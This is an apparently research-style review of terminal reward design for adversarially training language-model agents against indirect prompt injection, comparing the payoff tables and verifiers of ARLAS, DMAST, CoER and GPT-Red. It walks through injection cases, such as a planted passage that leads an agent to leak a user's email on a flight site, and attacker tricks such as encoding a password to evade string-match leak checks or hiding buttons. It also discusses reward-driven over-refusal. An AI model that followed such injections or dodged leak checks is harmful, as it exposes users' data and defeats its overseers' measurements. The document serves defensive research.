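# Terminal rewards for leakage, task success and failure in the adversarial training of language-model agents

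## Background: an agent, an attacker and a score at the end

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task for a user by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email client or a payment system. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in the text. One way to harden an agent against this is adversarial training, in which a second language model, the attacker, writes malicious text for the agent to encounter during training tasks. In the simplest form of this training, each model receives a single score, called a terminal reward, only when the attempt ends. The score depends on whether the agent leaked private data, finished the task, or failed or ran out of steps.

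### How an injection reaches the agent

An agent works in a loop, which *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. At each step the model receives its developer's standing instructions, the user's task, and a record of everything it has done and read so far. It then produces text and, usually, one or more tool calls. Software runs the calls and adds the results to the record, and the loop repeats until the model produces a step with no tool call. Unlike the instructions and the task, a web page or email that a tool returns could come from anyone.

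An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material returned to the agent and meant to redirect it. The user's own request is benign. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023), the best-known early demonstration, showed that text in retrieved web pages and emails could compromise real applications. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) traces the weakness to how current models handle instructions, which they should trust, and data, which they should not. Both arrive as text in the same context, and the models do not separate them perfectly. The same Google DeepMind paper found that models which follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, so greater capability does not automatically fix the problem.

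In an example from *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco on 1 January 2025. The page lists one flight at $300 and one at $350, each with a button to add it. The agent also has the user's name, email address and password, with a warning to use them only if the task requires it. The attacker sees the task and the page, and writes a short passage that poses as a technical requirement of the site and asks for details identifying the user. The training software inserts this passage into the page's text. The agent reads it along with the fares, reasons that it must file a support ticket before it can book, and types the user's name and email address into a form field. The booking required neither detail, and the agent should have pressed the button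 beside the $300 flight.

### Why fixed collections of attacks were too narrow

One remedy is to train the agent to ignore a collection of known attacks, but Wang and colleagues object that people write these collections by hand, which limits their variety. Methods that let a program mutate the attacks still start from human-written examples and use kinds of mutation that people designed. Writing injections by hand for many different tasks does not scale, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), and it is now common to pair an automated search for attacks with adversarial training. *GPT-Red* (2026), a company announcement from OpenAI, similarly reports that human red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, produces useful examples, but far fewer and less varied ones than training needs.

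This narrowness shows when the attack can change. He and colleagues tested seven defences on the small model Qwen3-4B, first with fixed attacks and then with adaptive ones, which a search procedure repeatedly revises based on the defended agent's responses. For each defence they took the most successful attack of each kind. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding gap was 11.5 percentage points. The choice of cases may explain part of the gap, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. Only one of the seven defences, Meta-SecAlign, works by training the agent itself on prepared attacks. It was in a group of defences that looked strong against fixed attacks but had attack success rates of up to 50% against adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues found the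 same pattern with Gemini, where small changes to an attack got past defences that had done well on a fixed test set.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain this as overfitting: a model trained on a limited set of attacks soon learns those particular patterns and stays open to others. An attacker that learns alongside the agent could keep producing new patterns, but He and colleagues point out that an attacker that maximises its reward can also find one trick that works and repeat it. More attacks then add little to what the agent learns.

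### Episodes, rewards and games

The training systems all use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first step until a program or a judge scores it. A policy is the rule a player uses to pick its next action from what it can see. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A reward is a number that training is meant to maximize.

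Dense rewards arrive at many steps, for example a small reward for opening the right page and another for comparing the two fares. A terminal reward arrives only at the end of the episode, and every earlier step receives zero. Terminal rewards are easier to specify because someone has to define only a good outcome, without assigning a value to each click. However, they carry less information. If the booking attempt ends in a leak, the final reward does not show which step went wrong.

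A two-player Markov game models two players acting in a shared, changing situation. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the actions taken in it. In the flight booking, the state includes the task and the current page. The attacker's action is a passage of text, and the agent's action is a tool call, after which the browser supplies a new page. The players may see different things, and in this example the attacker never sees the password it is trying to obtain. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A general-sum game doesn't have this restriction.

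### How a score changes a model

Policy-gradient learning uses rewards to change a model's weights. The model attempts a task, choosing its tokens partly at random, and each attempt, or episode, receives a reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens from better-than-expected episodes more probable and those from worse-than-expected episodes less probable. Because the model is never shown the correct action, it has to produce a good one by chance before training can reinforce it.

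"Better than expected" needs a number, and that number is the advantage: how far an action's result lies above or below some baseline. Its sign sets the direction of the update and its magnitude sets the size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes the baseline from other attempts at the same task. The model makes $G$ attempts, and if attempt $g$ ends with reward $r_g$, its advantage is

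$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an agent tries the flight booking four times, earning +1 for one safe booking and −1 for each of three failures. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token the agent produced in an attempt receives that attempt's value, whatever the token contributed.

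Two mechanisms limit how much a single batch of results can change the model. The first is clipping, which in the settings that Wang and colleagues use means that the training objective gives no further credit once a favoured token's probability has risen by 30% or a disfavoured token's has fallen by 10%. The second is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its state at the start of reinforcement learning.

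Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a critic also uses clipped updates, but its baseline comes from the critic, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from each point in the episode. Different actions in one episode can therefore receive different advantages, and the method does not need a group of attempts at the same task.

### Four training systems

The flight example comes from ARLAS (Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Agent Safety), which Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, published in October 2025. ARLAS trains separate attacker and agent models, and the researchers ran it separately with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, whose weights are public. Each model first imitates successful episodes played by larger models of the same family, then learns by GRPO from groups of 16 attempts. Training takes place in a simulated web environment called BrowserGym. At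 every step, the attacker reads the page and writes a passage, the software inserts it at a random line, and the agent replies with one tool call. An episode lasts at most five steps, so the attacker gets up to five tries at the same booking. The researchers call this a zero-sum game, although an attempt that fails without a leak penalizes both players.

*Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST), published by Liu, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google in March 2026, extended the scheme to agents that look at a page as well as read it. The agent receives a screenshot and an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels. The attacker inserts code into the live page, which changes both the picture and the outline. On the flight page, it could draw a false error box over the fares. A single Gemma 3 12B model plays both roles under different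 instructions. Before reinforcement learning, it learns to imitate a larger Gemma model, then trains on examples in which the reasoning keeps to the task and never mentions the planted material. As in ARLAS, the attacker sees the clean page and alters it, and the agent then acts on the altered version. The software removes the alteration before the next step. DMAST also uses GRPO, groups of 16 and a limit of five steps.

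*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system from South China University of Technology called Co-Evolution and Refinement. The attacker and agent both start from Qwen3.5-9B, but they have separate weights and learn by PPO, each with its own critic. The tasks cover seven domains, including banking, travel and shopping. The attacker gets a turn only when a tool returns material containing a prepared slot, and each slot opens once. It sees the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, so it can adjust. If the agent ignored a passage among the flight results, the attacker might write a different one for the confirmation email. A successful attack closes the remaining slots, but the agent continues its task, whereas ARLAS stops the episode at the leak. The researchers model the interaction as a general-sum game. After this adversarial training, they train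 the agent further on safe, successful demonstrations that stronger models produced while under attack.

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI published in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started it from the company's GPT-5.5 and trained it against a varied set of OpenAI models, on tasks that include web browsing, email, calendars and programming. Besides leaks, its goals include running untrusted code and deleting files. For each episode, the software chooses a task, a malicious goal and the one place where the attacker may write. The attacker tries drafts on the agent, revises them in light of what the agent did, and submits one final attack. The software discards the trial runs, checks that the final attack follows the rules and inserts it, and the agent resumes from that point. In the flight-booking example, the attacker could fail many times in trial runs before its final passage was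 added to the page. OpenAI used the finished attacker to generate injections for training a later model, GPT-5.6.

### Test suites and measures

BrowserGym presents web tasks as text, using the accessibility tree in place of the full page. Some of the BrowserGym tasks in ARLAS come from MiniWob++, a set of small web exercises such as entering a date or finding an item in a menu. Liu and colleagues used 125 of these exercises and held back 28 for testing. They also chose 100 tasks of easy or medium difficulty from VisualWebArena, which has more realistic sites where images matter. These web tasks were not designed to test for leaks, so the researchers give the agent invented passwords and other personal details that an attacker can try to steal.

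AgentDojo, by contrast, is a security benchmark. Its four suites cover office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. It has one automatic check for the user's task and another for the attacker's. AgentDyn adds suites for shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and daily life. Zhang and colleagues evaluate on all seven suites, which together contain 157 user tasks and 1,189 pairings of a user task with an attack goal. In their standard form, both benchmarks use injections that are not tailored to the model under test. *RAISED* (2026), a defence tested this way, limits its claims to such fixed attacks and leaves robustness to adaptive ones an open question. The CoER evaluation adds a trained attacker that adapts during the episode.

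Three measures recur. The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker reaches its goal, which for ARLAS and DMAST is a leak. Task success is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the user's task. Safe task completion is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. If $I_{\text{atk}}$ equals 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $I_{\text{task}}$ does the same for the task, the three measures are the averages of $I_{\text{atk}}$, $I_{\text{task}}$ and $I_{\text{task}}(1-I_{\text{atk}})$.

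Papers define "task success" differently. Zhang and colleagues report all three quantities separately, while the "task success rate" in ARLAS and DMAST excludes episodes with a leak, so it measures safe task completion. Under the CoER definitions, an agent that books the $300 flight but also gives away the user's email address would raise both attack success and task success, but not safe completion. An agent that refuses to open any page has the best possible attack success rate, zero, but books no flights. For this reason, He and colleagues require a defended agent to keep completing the user's task under attack, and to complete tasks on clean pages about as often as the undefended model.

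## The payoff for each way an episode can end

A payoff table lists the reward each side receives for each way an episode can end. In ARLAS, Wang and colleagues distinguish three endings: a leak, safe task completion, and failure, which covers both getting the task wrong and running out of steps.

| How the episode ends | Attacker | Agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Safe task completion | −1 | +1 | 0 |
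| Failure or step limit | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In the flight booking, if the agent types the user's email address into the planted field, the attacker gets +1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent books the $300 flight without leaking anything, it gets +1 and the attacker gets −1. If the agent gives up, or is still looking at fares after five steps, both get −1. The payoffs don't depend on how serious a leak is, so the agent gets the same −1 for disclosing a name as for disclosing a password. Liu and colleagues use the same payoffs for DMAST.

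### Zero-sum in name only

Both papers describe the game as zero-sum, but it is general-sum, because the two rewards add up to −2 after a failure and to a different total after other endings. A constant nonzero total would be harmless, since adding a fixed amount to one side's rewards does not change its best strategy. Rescaling the rewards cannot make this game zero-sum, because a leak and a failure are worth the same to the agent but opposite amounts to the attacker, so the attacker's reward cannot be calculated from the agent's. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that safety training in general is general-sum, because the two sides' aims are different but not exact opposites.

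Whether the game is zero-sum matters because, in a zero-sum game, the agent has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average reward whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has a strategy that keeps the agent from getting more. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) base a safety proof on this property in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their system, Self-RedTeam, a chat model plays both an attacker that writes requests and a defender that answers them. For the proof, a judge scores each answer between −1 and 1, the defender tries to raise the score, and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, every answer scores at least 0, which counts as safe.

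The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly 0. If some request could push the defender below 0, the attacker would send it, and the defender would then do better by refusing, so the two could not have been at equilibrium. This argument fails for ARLAS for two reasons. The ARLAS attacker tries to cause leaks rather than to minimize the agent's reward. And refusing earns the agent −1, the same as leaking, so the agent cannot avoid the worst payoff by refusing.

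### What the average rewards measure

Let $p_S$, $p_L$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities of safe completion, a leak and a failure. They add up to 1. Under the ARLAS and DMAST payoffs the average rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{agt}}] = p_S - p_L - p_F = 2p_S - 1$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{atk}}] = p_L - p_S - p_F = 2p_L - 1$$

The agent's average reward therefore depends only on how often it completes the task safely, and the attacker's depends only on how often the agent leaks. Replacing failures with leaks, or leaks with failures, does not change the agent's average reward.

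An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that an agent's average reward can hide a large increase in leaks. They ran 1,000 MiniWob++ episodes of each type of attack against an untrained Gemma 3 27B agent. When the attack changed only the text outline of the page, the agent completed 15.9% of episodes safely and leaked in 24.1%. When the attack changed both the outline and the screenshot, the agent completed 15.8% safely and leaked in 35.7%. The agent's average reward would be −0.68 in both cases, although it leaked about one and a half times as often in the second. The attacker's average reward would rise from −0.52 to −0.29.

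An agent trained on these payoffs still has a reason to avoid leaks, because a leak ends the episode before the agent can succeed. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely the agent was to succeed. A leak lowers its expected payoff by nearly two points, from almost +1 to −1, if it would almost certainly have booked the flight, but makes no difference to the payoff if it was going to fail anyway.

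### A smaller penalty for failure

Zhang and colleagues separate the two bad endings. A CoER agent that completes its task after a successful attack still gets the full penalty.

| How the episode ends | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task completed | 0 or 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | 0 or 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds, task completed or not | 1.0 | −1.0 |

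The 0.05 is a small bonus for an attacker that fails but has kept to the required format. If $U$ is the rate of safe task completion and $A$ the attack success rate, harmless failures make up the remaining $1-U-A$, and the agent's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{agt}}] = U - A - 0.2(1-U-A) = 1.2\,U - 0.8\,A - 0.2$$

A safe completion is worth 1.2 more than a harmless failure, and a successful attack is worth 0.8 less. With these payoffs, the Gemma agent's average in the DMAST experiment would fall from about −0.20 under the text-only attack to −0.30 under the combined one, reflecting the additional leaks. Zhang and colleagues note that the formula holds only when both rates come from the same set of episodes. Their overall figures for safe completion, for example, include tasks without an attack, while their overall attack success rate excludes them.

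They call the game general-sum because, after a correctly formatted attack fails, the attacker's reward is fixed but the agent's still depends on whether it finishes the task. The two rewards add up to 1.05 if it does and −0.15 if it does not. The same is true in ARLAS and DMAST, where the attacker always gets −1 after a failed attack, while the agent gets +1 or −1.

### When to go on and when to stop

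The payoffs also determine how much risk an agent should accept. Suppose the agent reaches a long passenger form in which the attacker has planted extra fields. If it goes on, it completes the booking safely with probability $q$ and otherwise leaks. If it stops, the task fails. Let $s$, $f$ and $l$ be the agent's payoffs for success, failure and a leak. Going on is the better choice when its average payoff exceeds the payoff for failing:

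$$q s + (1-q)\,l > f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{f-l}{s-l}$$

The ARLAS threshold is $(-1+1)/(1+1) = 0$, so any chance of success justifies the risk. The CoER threshold is $(-0.2+1)/(1+1) = 0.4$. An agent with a 30% chance of getting through the form safely should therefore continue under the ARLAS payoffs and stop under CoER's. Training favours whichever choice earned more on average, so the model does not have to calculate the threshold.

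Going on can also end in a harmless failure, for instance if the agent enters the wrong date. If the probability of a leak is $r$, and the agent fails harmlessly whenever it neither succeeds nor leaks, the condition becomes

$$q\,(s-f) > r\,(f-l)$$

Under CoER's payoffs, this condition becomes $1.2q > 0.8r$, so success must be more than two-thirds as likely as a leak. Under ARLAS's payoffs, the right-hand side is zero, so the probability of a leak does not affect the decision.

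Exams for language models raise the same problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model then scores best by always guessing, just as an ARLAS agent does best by always continuing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a required confidence level in the exam's instructions and setting the penalty for errors to match. With one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile above 90%, which are the same values the threshold formula gives.

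A designer can also choose the threshold first and use the formula to find the penalty for a leak. To make a CoER agent stop unless it is 90% sure of finishing safely, with the other two payoffs unchanged, the penalty would have to be 11 instead of 1. As the penalty grows, the threshold approaches 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large the penalty for entering an unsafe state must be to ensure that the best policy always chooses safe actions. The proof compares the most an unsafe action could earn with the least that staying safe would earn. For a web agent, however, giving up is nearly always a safe action, so a very large penalty could train the agent to avoid leaks by never attempting the task.

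### How payoffs teach refusal

The threshold also reaches 1 when $f = s$, meaning that the agent earns the full reward just for resisting the attack. Opening the flight page then cannot raise the agent's reward and might lower it, so the best policy is to refuse every task that involves outside material. Wallace and colleagues avoid this in GPT-Red by requiring the agent under attack to both ignore the malicious instruction and solve its original task.

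Training a chat model to avoid harmful answers can also make it refuse harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with another defence, LLM-LAT, which nearly eliminated harmful answers. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% after LLM-LAT training. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. After Self-RedTeam training, both models answered about 95% or more. Self-RedTeam draws half of its starting requests from harmless ones and rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

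The evidence for web and tool agents is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested Lifelong Defender, a model that had learned to resist harmful requests in conversation. Adaptive injections succeeded against it in only 2.4% of cases, but it completed only 7.6% of tasks without an attack, compared with 77.9% for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. Lifelong Defender comes from a different line of models, and it may simply lack skill with tools.

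Liu and colleagues report "refusal collapse" in an agent that was given strict security instructions but no training. On VisualWebArena, leaks fell from 41.2% to 8.2% of episodes, and safe completion fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the fall in completion could be due to chance. On MiniWob++, the same instructions reduced leaks without reducing completion. The instructions may well have made the agent too cautious on the harder sites, but because the agent was not trained, the results are little evidence of what it would have learned from a reward.

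### Why the attacker earns nothing from a failed task

The ARLAS attacker receives the same penalty for a harmless failure as for a safe booking. If the game were zero-sum, the attacker would receive +1 for a harmless failure, since the agent receives −1. The attacker could then win by making the task impossible, without obtaining any data.

An attacker may try to stop the agent from using the submit button. In ARLAS it can only add text, so it could at most claim that the button no longer works, but in DMAST it could cover the button with a box. If it only covers the button at every step, the agent cannot book the flight, and the episode ends in failure. With zero-sum payoffs the attacker would receive +1 every time, the highest reward available, and would have no reason to learn how to obtain data. With the actual payoffs it receives −1, the same as if it had done nothing and the agent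 had booked the flight.

The payoffs remove the direct reward for sabotage but do not penalize it, and it can still help such an attacker in other ways. With the real button hidden, the agent may be more willing to use a planted form that asks for the user's email address. Blocking the booking also gives the attacker more tries, because a completed booking ends the episode. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of causing a leak. If the agent finishes in one step, the attacker's average reward is −0.8. Blocking the booking for all five steps raises the chance of at least one leak to 41% and the average reward to −0.18.

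Blocked pages are also bad for training the agent. If success is impossible, stopping, failing and leaking all earn it −1, so the reward gives it no reason to keep the email address private. Under CoER's payoffs, it would get −0.2 for stopping but −1.0 for leaking.

Earlier work on training environments encountered the incentive to sabotage. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one network to build mazes and another to solve them. When the builder's reward was the negative of the solver's score, the builder was rewarded for walling off the goal, and the solver made little progress. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers raised the adversary's strength gradually over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary was at full strength, the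 robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second solver that attempts the same maze. The builder's reward is the second solver's score minus the first's. This difference estimates the first solver's regret, the gap between what it achieved and what it could have achieved. If the maze is impossible, both solvers score zero, so the builder's reward is also zero. Because faster solutions score higher, the builder gains most from the easiest maze that the first solver fails and the second solves. Solvers trained this way later completed a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%, compared with 10% and 0% for solvers trained against the purely hostile builder.

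Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, applied the idea to websites, including flight-booking sites. Their adversary assembles pages from 40 ready-made parts, such as menus, forms and shopping carts. They found that when a page is solvable but so hard that both agents fail, the difference between the agents' scores is close to zero, so the regret measure gives the adversary little indication that it should build something easier. They therefore added a penalty for complex pages that neither agent can solve and a reward for complex pages that at least one can.

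ARLAS and DMAST need no second agent because the attacker has a specific goal, getting the user's data, and can be rewarded for that alone. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues usually check separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed its task, and they give the attacker 0 for an attack that breaks the rules. When the attacker replaces an image in a search result or document, one rule requires the original task to remain solvable. For example, a forged receipt must keep the amounts the user asked about. A similar rule would forbid hiding the submit button or using delay to get more tries.

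In the conversational setting studied by Paulus and colleagues, an attacker whose reward is the negative of the defender's can win by sabotage, making the defender produce gibberish instead of a helpful answer or a proper refusal. They argue that this makes the attacker's job too easy and leaves the defender poorly trained, so they instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

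Rewarding the attacker only for leaks leaves a gap, which these chat systems avoid. A planted notice that the airline's site is fraudulent might persuade the agent to abandon a legitimate booking. The user would lose the booking, but the ARLAS attacker would get −1, so it has no reason to write such notices and the agent gets little practice at ignoring them. With a regret-based reward, the attacker would gain from the notice if a second agent ignored it and booked the flight, but would gain nothing from a hidden button that stopped both agents.

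### Should a leak cost more than a failure?

One argument against punishing leakage and task failure equally is that a user can retry a failed booking but cannot take back a disclosed password. Equal punishment favours an agent that completes 51% of its tasks and leaks in the other 49% over one that completes 50% and never leaks. It also removes any incentive to protect data on the tasks that the agent is least able to complete.

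Liu and colleagues justify the penalty for failure by arguing that it makes the agent complete the task rather than just refuse to act. This is a good reason to penalise failure, but it doesn't show that failure must be penalised as heavily as a leak. Under CoER's payoffs, an agent that refuses everything averages −0.2, while one that completes everything safely averages 1.0, so refusal is unattractive there too if the agent has a reasonable chance of success.

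That condition gives the better argument for equal punishment. Under CoER's payoffs, refusing every task scores higher than attempting them once leaks are more than one and a half times as common as safe completions. On VisualWebArena, the untrained Gemma 3 12B agent leaked in 41.2% of episodes and completed 6.2% safely. CoER's payoffs would give it an average of −0.46, while refusing everything would give it −0.2. Early training might then teach it to refuse before it had learned to succeed. Under equal punishment, the same agent averages −0.88 by trying and −1 by refusing, so it always gains by trying. Zhang and colleagues started from a stronger model on different tasks. It completed 39.6% of episodes safely under adaptive attack, while the attacks succeeded in 41.3%. Its average under CoER's payoffs would be −0.06, so trying is better than refusing even with the milder penalty for failure.

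Imitating good examples before reinforcement learning can also bring a weaker agent past this point. When DMAST's reinforcement learning began, its agent completed 23.3% of held-out MiniWob++ episodes safely and leaked in 15.3%. On those tasks, CoER's payoffs would have given it −0.04 on average for trying and −0.2 for refusing. Equal punishment was therefore probably unnecessary to stop the agent from refusing every task there, although it may have been necessary on harder sites. The main experiments in the ARLAS, DMAST and CoER papers vary the opponents, training data and training stages but not the payoffs, so they do not measure how many leaks a separate penalty would prevent or how many fewer tasks the agent would complete.

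## Deciding whether a leak, a success or a failure occurred

Every payoff table relies on a verifier, the program or judge that decides how an episode ended. Training raises whatever score the verifier gives, so if the verifier records a leak as a safe booking, the agent becomes more likely to leak the same way again.

### Searching tool calls for private data

In ARLAS, BrowserGym reports whether the agent completed the task, and Wang and colleagues added the leak check. They invented the user's details, so their software can search for them in the parameters of each tool call, such as the text the agent types into a field. It records a leak if any of the details appears there. Liu and colleagues use the same method in DMAST. After each action, they check for a leak before checking whether the task is complete, so an action that did both would count as a leak.

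The search takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and involves no judge model that an attacker could mislead. It works well on the fake support ticket in the flight example, where the agent typed the email address unaltered. But it checks only the text, not who receives it or why.

Suppose the airline needs an email address to issue the ticket, and the agent's instructions permit that use. If the agent types the address, the string search still counts it as a leak and the episode ends. If the agent leaves the field blank, the booking fails. It gets −1 either way. The attacker gets +1 for the typed address even if the agent ignored everything the attacker wrote. This probably happened rarely in training, because the BrowserGym tasks do not include private data of their own. For the same reason, the agent got little practice at entering the address where it belongs. An agent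 that had learned never to type the address would lose almost no reward in training but would be unable to buy a ticket on a real site.

Ordinary words can also match by accident. Wang and colleagues give "forward the last email from Alice to Bob" as a sample task, and the user in their flight example is named Alice. If both appeared in one episode, an agent that searched the inbox for Alice would be counted as leaking the user's name. More distinctive invented values would avoid this.

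The search can also miss a real leak. If the agent converts a password to character codes before typing it, the original string never appears. An agent that then books the flight earns +1, even though the attacker obtained the password. The attacker earns −1, so training discourages it from asking for encoded data, and the agent rarely meets such requests. A low leak rate under this check is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle them. A trained attacker could learn to use encoding. In a different kind of task, one of the attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained used character codes to spell a forbidden word. The search would probably also miss half a password. Wang and colleagues count "any subset" of the user's information as a leak, but this must mean any one of the details, since otherwise a single letter would qualify.

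The search skips text the agent writes outside its tool calls, which is mostly reasoning. This is the right choice in ARLAS, because only the tool call reaches the website. The paper's formal definition is broader and counts private data anywhere in the agent's response. Taken literally, it would penalize an agent for writing in its reasoning that it must not give out alice@email.com. But the narrower search would miss leaks if outsiders could read the agent's other text, such as a password in a chat reply to a customer.

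### Separate verifiers for the attack and the task

A string search would often fail in CoER's shopping tasks, because the agent may need a one-time passcode to complete a purchase and the attacker may want the same passcode. Zhang and colleagues therefore attach two deterministic programs to every training task, one that checks the user's task and one that checks the attacker's goal. Both inspect either the record of tool calls or the final state of the simulated environment. The attacker's goal is specific, usually a particular call with particular arguments or a particular piece of output, so the agent can use the passcode to pay without triggering the second program. But a disclosure by a route that the goal does not cover would not count.

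Because the programs work independently, both can report success in the same episode, and they often do. Zhang and colleagues ran the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on 949 cases from AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, with GPT-5.4 writing the attacks. The attack succeeded in 355 cases and the agent completed the user's task in 564. Both happened in 205 cases, so more than a third of the completed tasks were compromised, though a user who saw only the finished task would have had no reason to suspect it.

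Any compromise brings the full penalty, even if the agent completes the task. If the two results were added instead, with +1 for the task and −1 for the compromise, a compromised purchase would score 0. That is better than the −0.2 for a harmless failure, so an agent that could not finish the task without complying with a malicious request would score higher by complying and finishing than by stopping.

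Zhang and colleagues checked the verifiers by human review and against runs by strong models. Each task also has a reference solution that passes both checks, which shows that the agent can earn the full reward and that the attack verifier does not flag at least one correct way of doing the task. They discard any episode in which a verifier crashes, because a crash in the attack verifier could otherwise be mistaken for a successful defence. According to the log of one training run, they excluded 3,865 of 129,216 attacked episodes, about 3%, because of evaluator errors or other faults that made the sample invalid.

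### Stopping at the leak or running to the end

ARLAS ends an episode as soon as the agent leaks or completes the task. This saves computation and identifies the action that caused the leak, but it doesn't show whether the agent would still have completed the task after a leak, or disclosed more. In CoER, the agent continues after a successful attack until it gives a final answer or exhausts its budget, and both verifiers then judge the whole run.

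After a compromise, these extra steps do not change the agent's reward, but they let the researchers count tasks that the agent finished while compromised, which is not possible with ARLAS.

Running the episode to its end matters more when the leak comes after the task is finished. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the user asked the agent to deal with an urgent email and buy light bulbs, and an injected notice asked for a phone number. The untrained agent completed the purchase and then sent the number. CoER's final check counts this as a successful attack. If the verifier had stopped the episode at the purchase, as ARLAS would, the agent would have earned +1 and the attacker −1. An attacker trained under that rule gets no reward for an injection that takes effect after the task is finished, and the agent gets no practice at resisting one.

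The light-bulb case comes from logs that kept mostly failures, so it shows that late leaks happen but not how often. In the AgentLAB figures, stopping at the first leak or completed task would have missed at most 205 leaks. Those are the cases where both the attack and the task succeeded, and the leak would have been missed only if the task was completed first. In the 150 cases where the attack succeeded and the task failed, the leak would still have been recorded.

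A check at the end of a run cannot detect harm that appears later. For example, an agent might save the passcode to long-term memory and disclose it in another session. CoER resets both players' histories between episodes, so its training does not cover this case.

### Ruling out attacks that no real adversary could make

A verifier also has to check that the attacker changed only what a real attacker could control. That might include a product review, but not the user's request or the way the search tool works. If the training attacker could rewrite the request to ask for the password, the agent would obey and the attacker would win. The agent could learn nothing useful from losing, because it cannot tell the forged request from a genuine one.

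For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues let the attacker change one tool response or a set of ordinary files. It may not change privileged files, including the one that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. Some tasks also require the attack to match the tool's normal output format or stay under a length limit. Programs and language models check each submission. An invalid attack earns 0 even if it would have worked, so breaking the rules is never the attacker's best option as long as a valid success earns more. Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and judged the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

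An attacker can follow all these rules and still win because the success check is faulty. In one task used by Wallace and colleagues, the model's instructions prohibited emoji, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program would count as a violation. The model would lose the episode without having done anything harmful, and training on such episodes could make it reluctant to answer in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. Grading errors also affected their final tests, where the only apparent success against GPT-5.6 on a set of human-written attacks turned out on inspection to be a mistake by the grader.

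GPT-Red's training also includes conversations in which the attacker tries to get a harmful answer from a chat model. A rubric measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and two filters remove easy wins. One rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and need only a superficial change, such as a translation, since the answer would give the user no new information. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

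### Rewarding appropriate disclosure

None of these checks gives the agent credit for disclosing the user's email address on the airline's own form. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, this disclosure is proper because the flow of information suits its context, including the recipient and the purpose. Ghalebikesabi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*, applied the theory to web forms, using human judgements about common form-filling tasks. They got strong results simply by prompting leading models to reason about whether each disclosure was appropriate.

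Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, built the idea into a reward. Each training task divides the user's information into a set $A$ that the task needs and a set $D$ that should stay private. *It Takes Two* (2026), a follow-up from the Korean university KAIST, gives the reward as

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

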